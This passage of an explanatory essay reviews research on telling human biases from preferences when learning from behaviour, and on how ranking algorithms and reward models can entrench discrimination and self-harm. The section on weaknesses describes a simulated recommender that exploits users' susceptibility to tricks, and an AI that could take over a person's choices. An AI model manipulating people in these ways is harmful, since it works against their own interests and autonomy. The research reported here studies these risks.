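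Even if the AI found the right account, it could reverse every value in the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it was given. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ruth wants from the opposite.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account must be much more complex, and they support this with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. If they are wrong, simplicity might favour the right account over the three extreme pairs, but it would still not rule out the reversed account. The argument does not limit how well an AI can predict people. An AI could forecast all of Ruth's clicks without knowing whether they served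 her aims.

People nevertheless judge one another's biases all the time. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post about the same model, points out that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions because nobody can derive them from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

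Even good assumptions might not let an AI tell a bias from a preference if the person has no fixed reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct many of their preferences as they go and can't always compare their values on a single scale. Both "he prefers cake" and "he prefers fruit but makes mistakes" could be wrong about Joe, who takes whichever snack is nearer the front of the counter.

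### Building the mistakes into the model

Some mistakes go away with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This work could help an AI interpret a new driver's wrong turns, but it may be less useful for Ruth, who may have been skipping the same CVs for years without improving.

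Engineers can describe a lasting mistake in advance and use a computer to infer whether a person makes it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for impatience. In its model, a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures the person's impatience. Suppose a woman's $k$ is 1 and each step is a day. She would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 to her now. But she would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

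Evans and colleagues apply this to someone walking to lunch. She prefers a vegetarian cafe overall, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and doughnuts tempt her when she is near them. If she is naive about her impatience, she sets off for the cafe and ends up in the doughnut shop. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is evidence about what she wants, just as the deposit limit Tony set on Sunday is evidence about what he wants.

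The computer infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience could explain a person's walks. In one test, the walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same walks agreed. This is weak support, because the human figure had a seven-point margin of error and is therefore compatible with an even split.

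Their other experiments are more informative. They showed 120 people a walker who had already gone to the cafe twice, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of what she did next. Another 71 people saw a single walk with no history and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested false beliefs or simple preferences, for example that the walker hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop. The model's three most likely explanations for each walk matched the people's. So people readily explain behaviour by temptation, but mainly when they have other evidence of what the person wants.

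The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because its designers limited the mistakes it could consider. It leaves out anti-rational people, and it treats the walker's undiscounted values as her real preferences, even though she acts on her discounted values at the shop door. Both are normative assumptions. Human agreement shows that these assumptions are common, but not that they are correct, and Evans and colleagues want an alternative to human judgement as the standard. To apply the model to Ruth, engineers would have to add bias against minority candidates to the mistakes it can consider, and they would still need evidence to distinguish that bias from dislike.

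### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that psychology could supply this evidence. They compare AI developers to a submarine commander who has no windows and knows only how long each sonar pulse takes to return. The commander uses physics to convert those times into distances. Developers similarly need a theory to work backwards from behaviour, such as clicks, to the state of mind that produced it, which Kleinberg et al. call an inversion problem.

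Their example is a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. She has a weakness for Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and starts ordering large ones. More data would help it predict how much she will eat, but wouldn't reveal that the small bags were her way of limiting herself.

The same problem affects systems that learn from experts. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn to predict the ones they make when tired. Kleinberg et al. know of no such system that corrects for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

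They suggest comparing actions that differ in how automatic they are. People choose automatic actions quickly, with little deliberation. Ruth opens a CV almost without thinking, but she probably thinks before inviting someone to an interview. If her bias is automatic, it should affect which CVs she opens more than whom she invites.

Suppose the site finds that the gap between the groups is 0.89 units when Ruth spends five seconds on a CV, 0.60 at twenty seconds and 0.45 at a minute. With still more time, the gap might level off at 0.40 or fall to zero, and the site can't tell which from her data. Kleinberg et al. stress that an AI needs a mathematical theory of how bias changes with deliberation before it can extrapolate beyond its data. Psychologists usually predict only the direction of such effects, so most of these theories do not exist yet.

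Surveys can also help fill the gap. A company could ask a small sample of users what they want, in a way that encourages them to think, then learn how their answers relate to their clicks and apply the pattern to similar people. In the pantry example, a survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind this much less. Such corrections can be useful even if they are imperfect. For example, people click on the top search result partly because it is at the top, and search engines have improved their rankings by allowing for this.

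In a note, Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. Their method therefore assumes the reflective view and can't serve as evidence for it. They also acknowledge that in familiar situations, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones. An experienced manager's quick judgement of a CV may contain knowledge as well as prejudice.

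Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried inversion with language models. Their system takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, groups the person's actions and infers the motives behind them. Twelve participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, what an AI assistant proposed to do for them. Proposals based on the inferred motives averaged 4.60 for meeting the participants' underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

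The ratings show that people liked the proposals, which is some evidence that the system understood them. But it also told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and implied that this was a problem. He agreed there was a tension but didn't think it was bad for him. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the system had introduced its own normative assumption, that research should come first, which his screenshots could neither confirm nor refute.

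### Testing people instead of watching them

An AI can also change what happens to a person and see how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would expose a bias. Suppose Ruth repeatedly chooses between four recruitment agencies, each with a fixed chance of sending her a good recruit. She doesn't know these chances, but she learns from each result. She usually picks the agency that looks most promising and sometimes tries another. The AI sees which agency she picks but not how the recruits turn out.

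One kind of bias doesn't depend on what Ruth believes. She might recognise 75% of good recruits as good and mistake 15% of bad ones for good. An agency that succeeds 60% of the time would then appear to her to succeed only 51% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.4$). An unbiased manager whose agencies really had the success rates that Ruth perceives would choose exactly as she does. Biechy and colleagues proved that an AI could not tell the two managers apart by watching their choices, however long it watched. In simulations, every method they tried was right about 50% of the time.

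Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what Ruth already believes. She notices all of her favourite agency's successes, but the more confident she is in it, the more of its failures she interprets as successes. She may therefore stay with an inferior agency for ever. An AI could detect the bias by making the agency fail repeatedly. An unbiased manager would soon leave, but Ruth would stay.

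In simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to identify the biased user 95% of the time. A gentler test let users choose freely and made an agency fail only when they picked it. This test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 failures instead of 16. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did much worse as the observer. Given records of the choices and the forced failures, it judged correctly at most 68% of the time, although its confidence scores separated biased from unbiased users better than its verdicts did.

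The test works only if the user is already confident in the agency, her confirmation bias is strong, and the AI knows what form the bias takes. Forced failures may not reveal the constant kind of bias, because a user who never mistakes a failure for a success sees them exactly as an unbiased user would. Nobody has shown whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching. The paper's proof about observation and its successful test concern different biases, so it does not identify a bias that observation can never detect but intervention can.

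Biechy and colleagues have not tried the test on people. They expect that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they say developers should never fabricate outcomes. They also point out that detecting a bias does not by itself correct it or make the user better off.

A more basic difficulty in the case of Ruth and Graham is that the model assumes users all want successes and differ only in how well they perceive them. Graham might keep using an agency after sixteen bad recruits because it sends him only majority candidates. The test would then classify him as misreading the evidence, even though he was getting what he wanted.

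### What would separate Ruth from Graham

A recruitment site could try three less drastic changes. The table gives the likely results if Ruth's behaviour comes from automatic bias and Graham's from a settled preference.

| What the site does | Ruth | Graham | Assumption needed to call the gap a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives them more time** | The gap shrinks | The gap stays | Slower choices are closer to what a person wants |
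| **Hides candidates' ethnicity** | The gap closes | The gap closes | Ethnicity is not a legitimate reason to choose |
| **Shows them the figures later** | She regrets her choices | He stands by them | What people say they regret is sincere and correct |

Time pressure is the most promising of these for a large site, which can vary it without questioning anyone. Kleinberg et al. mention a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase bias, which matches the prediction for Ruth in the table. But Graham might also treat the groups more equally when he has longer to consider how his choices will look, and the site would then mistake his caution for a change in his preferences.

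Hiding ethnicity shows whether ethnicity caused the gap or whether the managers were responding to something else, such as sales experience, but it doesn't separate the two managers. If the gap remains after the site has removed every clue to ethnicity, it probably reflects other differences between the CVs. If the gap closes, Graham can still object that the site hid something he cared about, and the site can answer him only by appealing to a moral standard. The site also has to know each candidate's ethnicity to measure the gap. Kleinberg et al. make a similar point about social media, where a company that wants to correct a bias against posts from another group must record which group each poster belongs to.

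An AI can use regret to tell a bias from a preference, provided people report it honestly. A later part of *Normative assumptions* shows how an assumption about regret can make Occam's razor useful again. If people are always right about what they regret, an AI can compare their actions with their stated wishes. Someone who consistently acts in line with those wishes is probably rational. Although a person could still pursue her goals rationally but describe them backwards, or the reverse, the AI can now reject that kind of planner because it is more complicated.

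What people regret can also help an AI tell a bias from a preference. A follow-up to *Normative assumptions* distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own action, as when someone asks why she didn't stop to think. If Tony is sorry only on the nights when he loses, he may just dislike losing. Regret after a win as well is much better evidence that he thinks he shouldn't have been gambling. Even so, he might be too hard on himself, and his regret might pass by the weekend. An AI that always believed his regret would be favouring what he thinks the next morning over what he thought while gambling.

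Besides behaviour and words, evidence could come from how a person's brain reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who stays in a hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, an engineer could read the code and see which calculation it used. To do the same with a person, scientists would have to know what the signals in her brain stood for.

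An AI could reasonably treat Ruth's pattern as a bias if it faded when she took her time, disappeared when she couldn't see ethnicity, and embarrassed her when she saw the figures. A strict defender of revealed preference could reply that her quick clicks reveal her preferences as much as her slow ones do. Ruth could answer part of that objection by choosing for herself which assumption the AI makes. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me" as an example of an instruction a person might want an AI to follow. They add that a complete list of such assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand.

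### A model of someone's weaknesses

An AI that could separate Tony's wishes from his weaknesses could use that knowledge to help him or to exploit him. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from a thousand and earns a point whenever the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to people's preferences, such as its genre and story, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes a video is

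$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the ones she is most susceptible to. A close match on either raises the chance that she keeps watching, but she benefits only from a match with her preferences. Her benefit is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, with zero for whatever else she could have done with the time.

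| | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows everything and maximises viewing** | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| **Knows everything and picks what suits her best** | About 46% | About +3 |

The two recommenders have the same information about the user, so the difference comes entirely from their objectives. Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that maximised viewing but started with less information. One that started with only her preferences did the least harm at first, and became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked. One that started with only her weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could.

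Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of deducing them from behaviour and a model of bias. Their simulation supports the warning, though its exact figures follow from the formulas they chose. The advice is harder to follow because people's answers about what they value are also behaviour, so an AI needs some account of when those answers are mistaken. They also acknowledge that an AI that learns people's preferences will learn a good deal about how to influence them.

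Better objectives reduce the danger but don't remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that tries to maximise what a person wants but can also change how she behaves. If she is not fully rational, the AI can do better by taking over her choices than by leaving them to her. Their model can classify some manipulation as harmful, because it leads her to act against her own reward function. But by the same definition, an AI that fails to make her perfectly rational is also overriding her wishes, and they admit that the model has no notion of self-determination. An AI with a good model of Tony's temptations would therefore need a separate rule about how it may use that model. The rule might, for instance, let the AI use it to withhold betting offers but never to time them.

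## Whether learning from behaviour entrenches discrimination

A recruitment site can pass on Ruth's bias without any model of her weaknesses. If it ranks CVs by how likely she is to open them, minority candidates move down her list, and she may never scroll far enough to see them. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens, and whether it gets worse when an algorithm learns from choices people make in a hurry. They ran three online experiments and audited two of Facebook's algorithms.

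### How bias gets from clicks into rankings

Their model describes a person deciding whether to click on an item. Her utility $u$ is how much she would value it. The variable $g$ is 1 if the item comes from an out-group, meaning a group she doesn't belong to, and 0 if it comes from her own group. The bias $b$ is larger when she hurries. The probability of a click is the logistic function of $u(1 - bg)$:

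$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-u(1 - bg)\bigr)}$$

If $u$ is 1, she clicks on 73% of own-group items. If $b$ is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.4 when she hurries, she clicks on 71% of out-group items when unhurried and 65% when hurried. She values all these items equally, so the gap comes entirely from how she chooses. An algorithm that ranks by clicks will put out-group items lower, and lower still if it learns from hurried clicks.

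Agan and colleagues don't claim that hurry explains all prejudice. If Graham disliked minority candidates, that would lower his utility $u$ itself, and a ranking based purely on $u$ would still put them at the bottom.

The formula has a flaw, because multiplying $u$ by $1 - b$ moves it towards zero. That lowers the chance of a click when $u$ is positive but raises it when $u$ is negative. Ruth opens 30% of majority candidates' CVs, which implies a $u$ of about −0.85. With $b$ at 0.4, the formula predicts that she will open 38% of comparable minority CVs, but she opens 15%. The researchers' own participants chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw, so the formula would also predict that they preferred films recommended by out-group members. Subtracting the bias from $u$ fixes this. A penalty of 0.89 lowers Ruth's predicted rate from 30% to 15%, and the main prediction, that hurried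 choices produce more biased rankings, still follows.

Algorithms can also spread a bias to people and items it never applied to. A site has no click history for a new CV, so it predicts from the clicks on similar ones. If Ruth skips only minority candidates whose surnames she finds hard to pronounce, a site that records ethnicity but not surnames will mark down every minority candidate. And because the site pools data from many users, Nadia can drop off the screen even for a manager who has no bias.

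### Choosing films against the clock

In the first experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a list of 42, and the researchers promised them a link to watch one of their choices. The screen showed three films at a time, and participants could click to load more. Each film came with a real review and the name of the person recommending it, such as "Amanda A." Each name suggested a particular race and gender, and the researchers assigned the names to films at random, so differences between the films could not explain a preference for some names over others.

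The researchers gave about half the participants five minutes, told them this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, which the researchers described as plenty, and a slower clock. The difference in speed was modest. Hurried participants spent 3.8 minutes on the task on average, and the others spent 5.7. Still, some of the hurried participants found it stressful, and one compared the timer to a video game that had frightened them.

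A film counted as own-group if the recommender's name suggested that they shared the participant's race or gender. When participants had plenty of time, they chose 19.1% of the own-group films they saw and 18.2% of the others. When they hurried, they chose 19.4% and 16.4%. Hurrying lowered the rate for out-group films by nearly two percentage points and hardly changed the rate for own-group films. Agan and colleagues write that the unhurried gap was 1.4 points, but their regression table gives 0.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap grew by 2.1 points under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

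The second experiment repeated this with 753 white men, to make the groups easier to define. It found no significant preference for own-group films in either condition, and the gap was slightly smaller when participants hurried. (The paper describes the hurried gap of 0.5 percentage points as a 12% difference, but participants chose about 13% of the out-group films, so it was nearer 4%.) The design may have made a bias harder to find. Recommenders counted as in-group if they matched the participant's race or gender, so the only out-group recommenders for white men were women with Black or Hispanic names, who recommended about 15% of the films. The result is compatible with no effect of hurry and, barely, with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

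The researchers then used the choices to train one ranking algorithm for each condition in each experiment. They tested the algorithms on participants whose choices they had held back from training.

| | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, unhurried** | 0.9 points | 1.0 places |
| **Experiment 1, hurried** | 3.0 points | 2.7 places |
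| **Experiment 2, unhurried** | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| **Experiment 2, hurried** | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

All four algorithms ranked own-group films significantly higher, although only one of the four sets of choices showed a significant preference for them. In both experiments, the algorithm that learned from hurried choices was the more biased one.

### How a ranking can magnify a small bias

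Part of the explanation is that an algorithm ignores whatever it can't predict. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, the average click rate is one percentage point higher for own-group items than for out-group items. Click rates also vary by about one point because of features in the algorithm's data, such as a film's genre, and by about five points because of features missing from its data.

With these figures, the algorithm would turn a small difference in people's behaviour into a large difference in the order of the list. If someone picked one item from each group at random, the own-group item would have the higher click rate about 56% of the time. But the algorithm has no data on the five points of hidden variation, so it compares the items only by group and by the features in its data. It would rank the own-group item higher about 76% of the time.

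The same process makes the gap easier to detect. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large by chance if the groups were equal, and statisticians usually want it below 0.05. In simulated samples of 500 items, the average p-value was 0.12 for the click rates and 0.015 for the algorithm's predictions.

However, the algorithm would treat a chance difference in the same way. If minority candidates happened to get slightly fewer clicks in one month's data, a site that trained on that month would consistently rank them lower, and a test on its rankings would show a significant gap. Nadia would lose her place in the list whether the difference came from prejudice or chance. A significant gap is therefore good evidence that the algorithm treats two groups differently, but much weaker evidence that the people it learned from were prejudiced.

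In the second film experiment, averaging can explain how a preference too small to detect in people's choices became visible in the rankings, but not why the ranking learned from hurried choices was more biased than the one learned from unhurried choices. The hurried choices themselves were, if anything, slightly less biased. Chance differences in the training data might be responsible, or the algorithm may have found some combination of names and viewers that doesn't show up in the simple averages. The evidence that hurry itself increases bias therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

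A larger experiment could settle this. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan 2025), a trial registration with the same title as the earlier paper, describes a follow-up with two samples of 1,600 white men. Half of each sample would choose films without hurrying, and the rest would have a time limit, which is five minutes in one sample and one minute in the other. The trial's change log in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register their trials, shows that the team added the one-minute version in July 2025 because they did not know how rushed people had to be before they chose automatically. The team also changed the main outcome from own-group status to the recommender's "race and/or gender", which leaves more room to decide later which comparison counts. Each sample is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size of the original effect, but could easily miss an effect half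 as big. The trial was due to end in December 2025, but the registry lists no results.

### What a ranking does to the next choice

Discrimination becomes entrenched if a biased ranking makes people's later choices more biased and the algorithm then learns from those choices. Agan and colleagues tested the first step in a third experiment, with 757 white men who all had to hurry. Some saw the films in random order. The others saw them ranked by the algorithm trained on hurried choices from the second experiment. That algorithm put own-group films 8.3 places higher on average, about as much as it raised films in the viewer's favourite genre.

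With the random order, participants were 0.8 points more likely to choose an own-group film than an out-group film, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the algorithm's order, the gap was 4.3 points according to the regression table, though the paper's text gives 3.6. The researchers call this a "double penalty", since people's own bias and the films' position in the list both make out-group films less likely to be chosen. Participants looked at only about 27 of the 42 films, so a film near the bottom often had no chance of being chosen. Some of the effect may also have come from the instructions, which told participants in the algorithm group that the films were in order of what they would probably like most.

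An invented example shows how ranking by past clicks could amplify a bias. Suppose the recruitment site has 100 majority CVs and 100 comparable minority CVs, and Ruth looks at 100 of them. If the order is random, she sees 50 from each group and opens 15 majority CVs and seven or eight minority ones. If the site ranks by her past clicks, she might see 70 majority CVs and 30 minority ones, and open 21 majority CVs and four or five minority ones. She is as biased as before, but she now opens nearly five times as many majority CVs as minority ones, instead of twice as many.

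If the site treats every CV she didn't open as one she rejected, its estimate of her distaste will rise and it will rank minority candidates even lower. If it counts only the CVs she saw, the rates at which she opens them will still be 30% and 15%, and the loop will stop. But these rates would still be misleading if people favour whatever is near the top, as the third experiment suggests, so the site would also have to correct for position. That experiment did not include a second round of training, so it shows that a biased ranking changes choices but not that the bias keeps growing.

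### The Facebook audits

Choosing films in an experiment differs from using a website every day, so Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook. They compared News Feed, which ranks posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 Americans, users reported giving more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. This held on all nine measures, though the difference was slight on some. If acting with less thought makes people more biased, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

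In 2020 the researchers interviewed 662 American users over Zoom while the users shared their screens. Each user scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each one. The interviewer silently recorded each poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 then rated how familiar they found each of 60 people suggested as friends. The researchers repeated the audit with about 200 people in India, where they compared Hindus with Muslims.

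The table shows how many places higher each algorithm ranked members of the user's own group, after allowing for the user's ratings. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| **United States (race)** | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.2) |
| **India (religion)** | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.8) |

Users' own wishes had little more influence on ranking than this shift of about one place in 60. In the American feeds, a post that a user wanted to see one standard deviation more than usual ranked only 1.7 places higher. Own-group posts were also about two percentage points more likely to be among the first ten in the American feeds, but there was no detectable difference in India.

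The audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured people's own groups, but much weaker evidence that hurry was the reason. News Feed ranks posts mostly from people users already know, while People You May Know ranks people they may never have met, and Facebook doesn't publish how either works. Users may also be closer, on average, to friends from their own group. Agan and colleagues found that family members didn't explain the result, but this doesn't rule out close friendships. They acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of hurry.

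The finding of no bias in friend suggestions is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers reweighted their American sample, which was young and about 40% Asian, to match the national population, the estimated bias for People You May Know rose to about 0.35 places, with a margin of error wide enough to include a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the difference between the two algorithms could be due to chance. The audit also measured only the order of the first 60 posts or suggestions, so it would have missed any bias that excluded out-group members from those 60 altogether.

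### Whether users were being polite

The researchers' case that the bias was unwanted depends on what users said they wanted. In the American audit, users rated posts from their own group and from other groups almost identically. If those ratings were honest, users didn't want the bias in News Feed. But a white user who found his Black friends' posts less interesting might not have wanted to say so to an interviewer.

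Agan and colleagues give reasons to trust the ratings. They had not told users that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. They argue that a user who wanted to hide a preference would have had to keep track of their ratings for each group across 60 posts. They add that politeness should also have distorted the answers about friend suggestions, yet those showed no sign of bias.

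The first reason is the strongest. A user could appear unbiased without keeping a tally, by being a little generous to each out-group post. The comparison with friend suggestions doesn't help much either, because there the interviewers asked users how familiar the suggested people were, and few users would feel the need to be polite about that.

The paper also reports that 45% of the posts users most wanted to see came from their own group, compared with 51% of the first ten posts in their feeds and 60% of the posts they had recently liked or commented on. This looks like the double penalty again, with the algorithm more biased than users' wishes and their behaviour more biased still. However, elsewhere in the paper 60% of all posts from individuals were own-group, which is hard to reconcile with the two lower figures. The recent interactions also came from a smaller group of about 100 users,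 and many involved posts no longer in the feed, so the experiments are better evidence of a double penalty than these percentages.

### Reward models and stereotypes

Reward models learn from choices made much more slowly than clicks, because raters have to read two answers before picking one. If unwanted bias came only from haste, these models should have little of it.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models with two sets of questions about stereotypes. One item in the first set, BBQ, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The possible answers are that the Muslim did, that the Christian did, and that nobody can tell. One version gives no further information, so the last answer is correct. In another, the Christian has confessed. Elle recorded which answer each reward model scored highest.

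Two of the seven models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to favour the stereotyped answer, and Beaver never chose "nobody can tell". Two others leaned towards "nobody can tell", and the remaining three mostly picked the correct answer. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

Each item in the second set, StereoSet, contains a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM, one of the best performers on BBQ, consistently scored the stereotype above its opposite. Beaver showed no preference between the two, but it scored the irrelevant sentences just as highly, so it may have failed to interpret the question. A developer who used only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion about either model.

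Elle also tried telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This didn't reliably help, and it made two of the models more likely to reward stereotypes. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and Elle tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The results show that a reward model can favour stereotypes, but they are weak evidence of how often current chatbots do.

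### Text, raters and tired raters

A stereotype in a reward model may not come from its raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that learning remains in the reward model. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

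Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while models built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human judgements, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama version gave its highest score to the answer "Freedom", and the Gemma version to "Love".

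Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but with 77,000 human comparisons it levelled off without closing. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. In another developer's models, trained by a method that deliberately preserves more of the original language model, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

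These experiments concern broad values, and stereotypes may not behave in exactly the same way. But they show that reward models can have different preferences even when their raters made identical choices. If a reward model favours the stereotyped answer about the bombing, its raters may have picked such answers, or they may have picked too few good ones to overcome what the model had learned from the internet. In the second case, the raters did not reveal a preference for the stereotype, and replacing them with less prejudiced people might do little good.

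Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that labelling data under prolonged stress may also change which answers raters prefer. These effects will tend to cancel out in a large dataset if stress affects each rater differently, but not if it pushes many raters the same way.

Suppose rested raters pick a stereotyped answer over a fair one 45% of the time, and exhausted raters pick it 60% of the time. If each group supplies half the data, the stereotyped answer wins 52.5% of the comparisons, and the reward model will score it higher. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions would only make this result more statistically certain. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the problem, because raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias.

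Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test this hypothesis but have not measured any effect. They are mainly interested in whether distressed raters reward emotionally intense answers, so applying the hypothesis to prejudice goes a step further. The first film experiment gives some reason to take that step seriously, because it suggests that pressure can change whom people favour. It doesn't show that pressure would similarly affect a rater comparing two paragraphs.

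### Separating unwanted from endorsed prejudice

The difference between an unwanted prejudice and an endorsed one matters most for the choice of remedy. Collecting slower, more careful choices might correct a ranking that has learned from Ruth, who doesn't want her prejudice, but it would not correct one that has learned from Graham, who endorses his and might use the extra time to hide it.

The three-point gap in the film experiments could mean that nearly everyone leaned slightly towards familiar names, or that a few people strongly avoided unfamiliar ones. The experiments don't show which, because they compared one group of people who hurried with another group who didn't, and each person chose only four films. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same people making many choices, both with and without time pressure. A large recruitment site could do this with its regular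 users.

The site could then show each manager her own figures and let her decide in private whether to correct her future rankings. Her decision is better evidence than a survey answer about whether she regrets the figures, because it has consequences. Graham can tell an interviewer that he treats everyone equally without anything changing for him, but if he switches the correction on, he will see more of the candidates he wants to avoid. The decision has to be private because he might switch the correction on anyway if he thought his employer was watching. It also has to last, because a manager who turns the correction on out of embarrassment and off again a week later has not clearly endorsed either setting.

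An AI could help people make such a decision. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) suggest that algorithms could act as "thought partners" that bring people closer to reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together. They want an alternative both to leaving people's mistakes alone and to nudging everyone towards the same choice. Such an AI could show Ruth and Graham the same evidence and let them reach different conclusions. Researchers would need to vary how the AI presented the evidence to check whether the presentation had determined those conclusions.

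Developers would first have to find out whether a reward model's prejudice came from its raters. They could test the original language model for stereotypes before training it on raters' comparisons, then train one copy on comparisons from rested raters and another on comparisons from exhausted raters, and test both. If the stereotypes were there from the start and the raters' choices did not favour them, they would be evidence about the training text, not about what the raters wanted. If the stereotypes appeared only in the copy trained on exhausted raters' comparisons, the developers could show those raters their choices after a few days' rest and ask which they would change.

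## Whether learning from behaviour entrenches self-harmful choices

Unlike Ruth's clicks, which harm job applicants, Tony's bets mostly harm Tony himself. A company that trains its betting app on his behaviour may wrongly conclude that he would benefit from more midnight offers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how a platform can make this mistake even if its only aim is to make its users happy.

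### A user with two systems

In the model, a user looks at posts or videos one after another. Her impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the item in front of her, while her deliberate "system 2" thinks ahead. When an item appeals to system 1, she automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. It also decides whether she opens the app at all, knowing that system 1 may keep her there longer than she would like. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as her real ones, so they assume the reflective view from the start.

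Four quantities describe her situation:

- The value $\bar{v}$ is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- The outside option $W$ is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- The span $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- The moreishness $p$ is the probability that an item hooks system 1.

While she still wants more, she gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each item, and this lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that she gains nothing, but she loses $W$ on every further item until one fails to hook system 1. This adds another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value of the visit $S$ are therefore

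$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose that $W$ is 1, $\bar{v}$ is 3 and $q$ is 0.5, and that the platform changes only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 4 |
| **0.5** | 3 | 3 |
| **0.75** | 5 | 1 |
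| **0.8** | 6 | 0 |
| **Above 0.8** | 0 | 0 |

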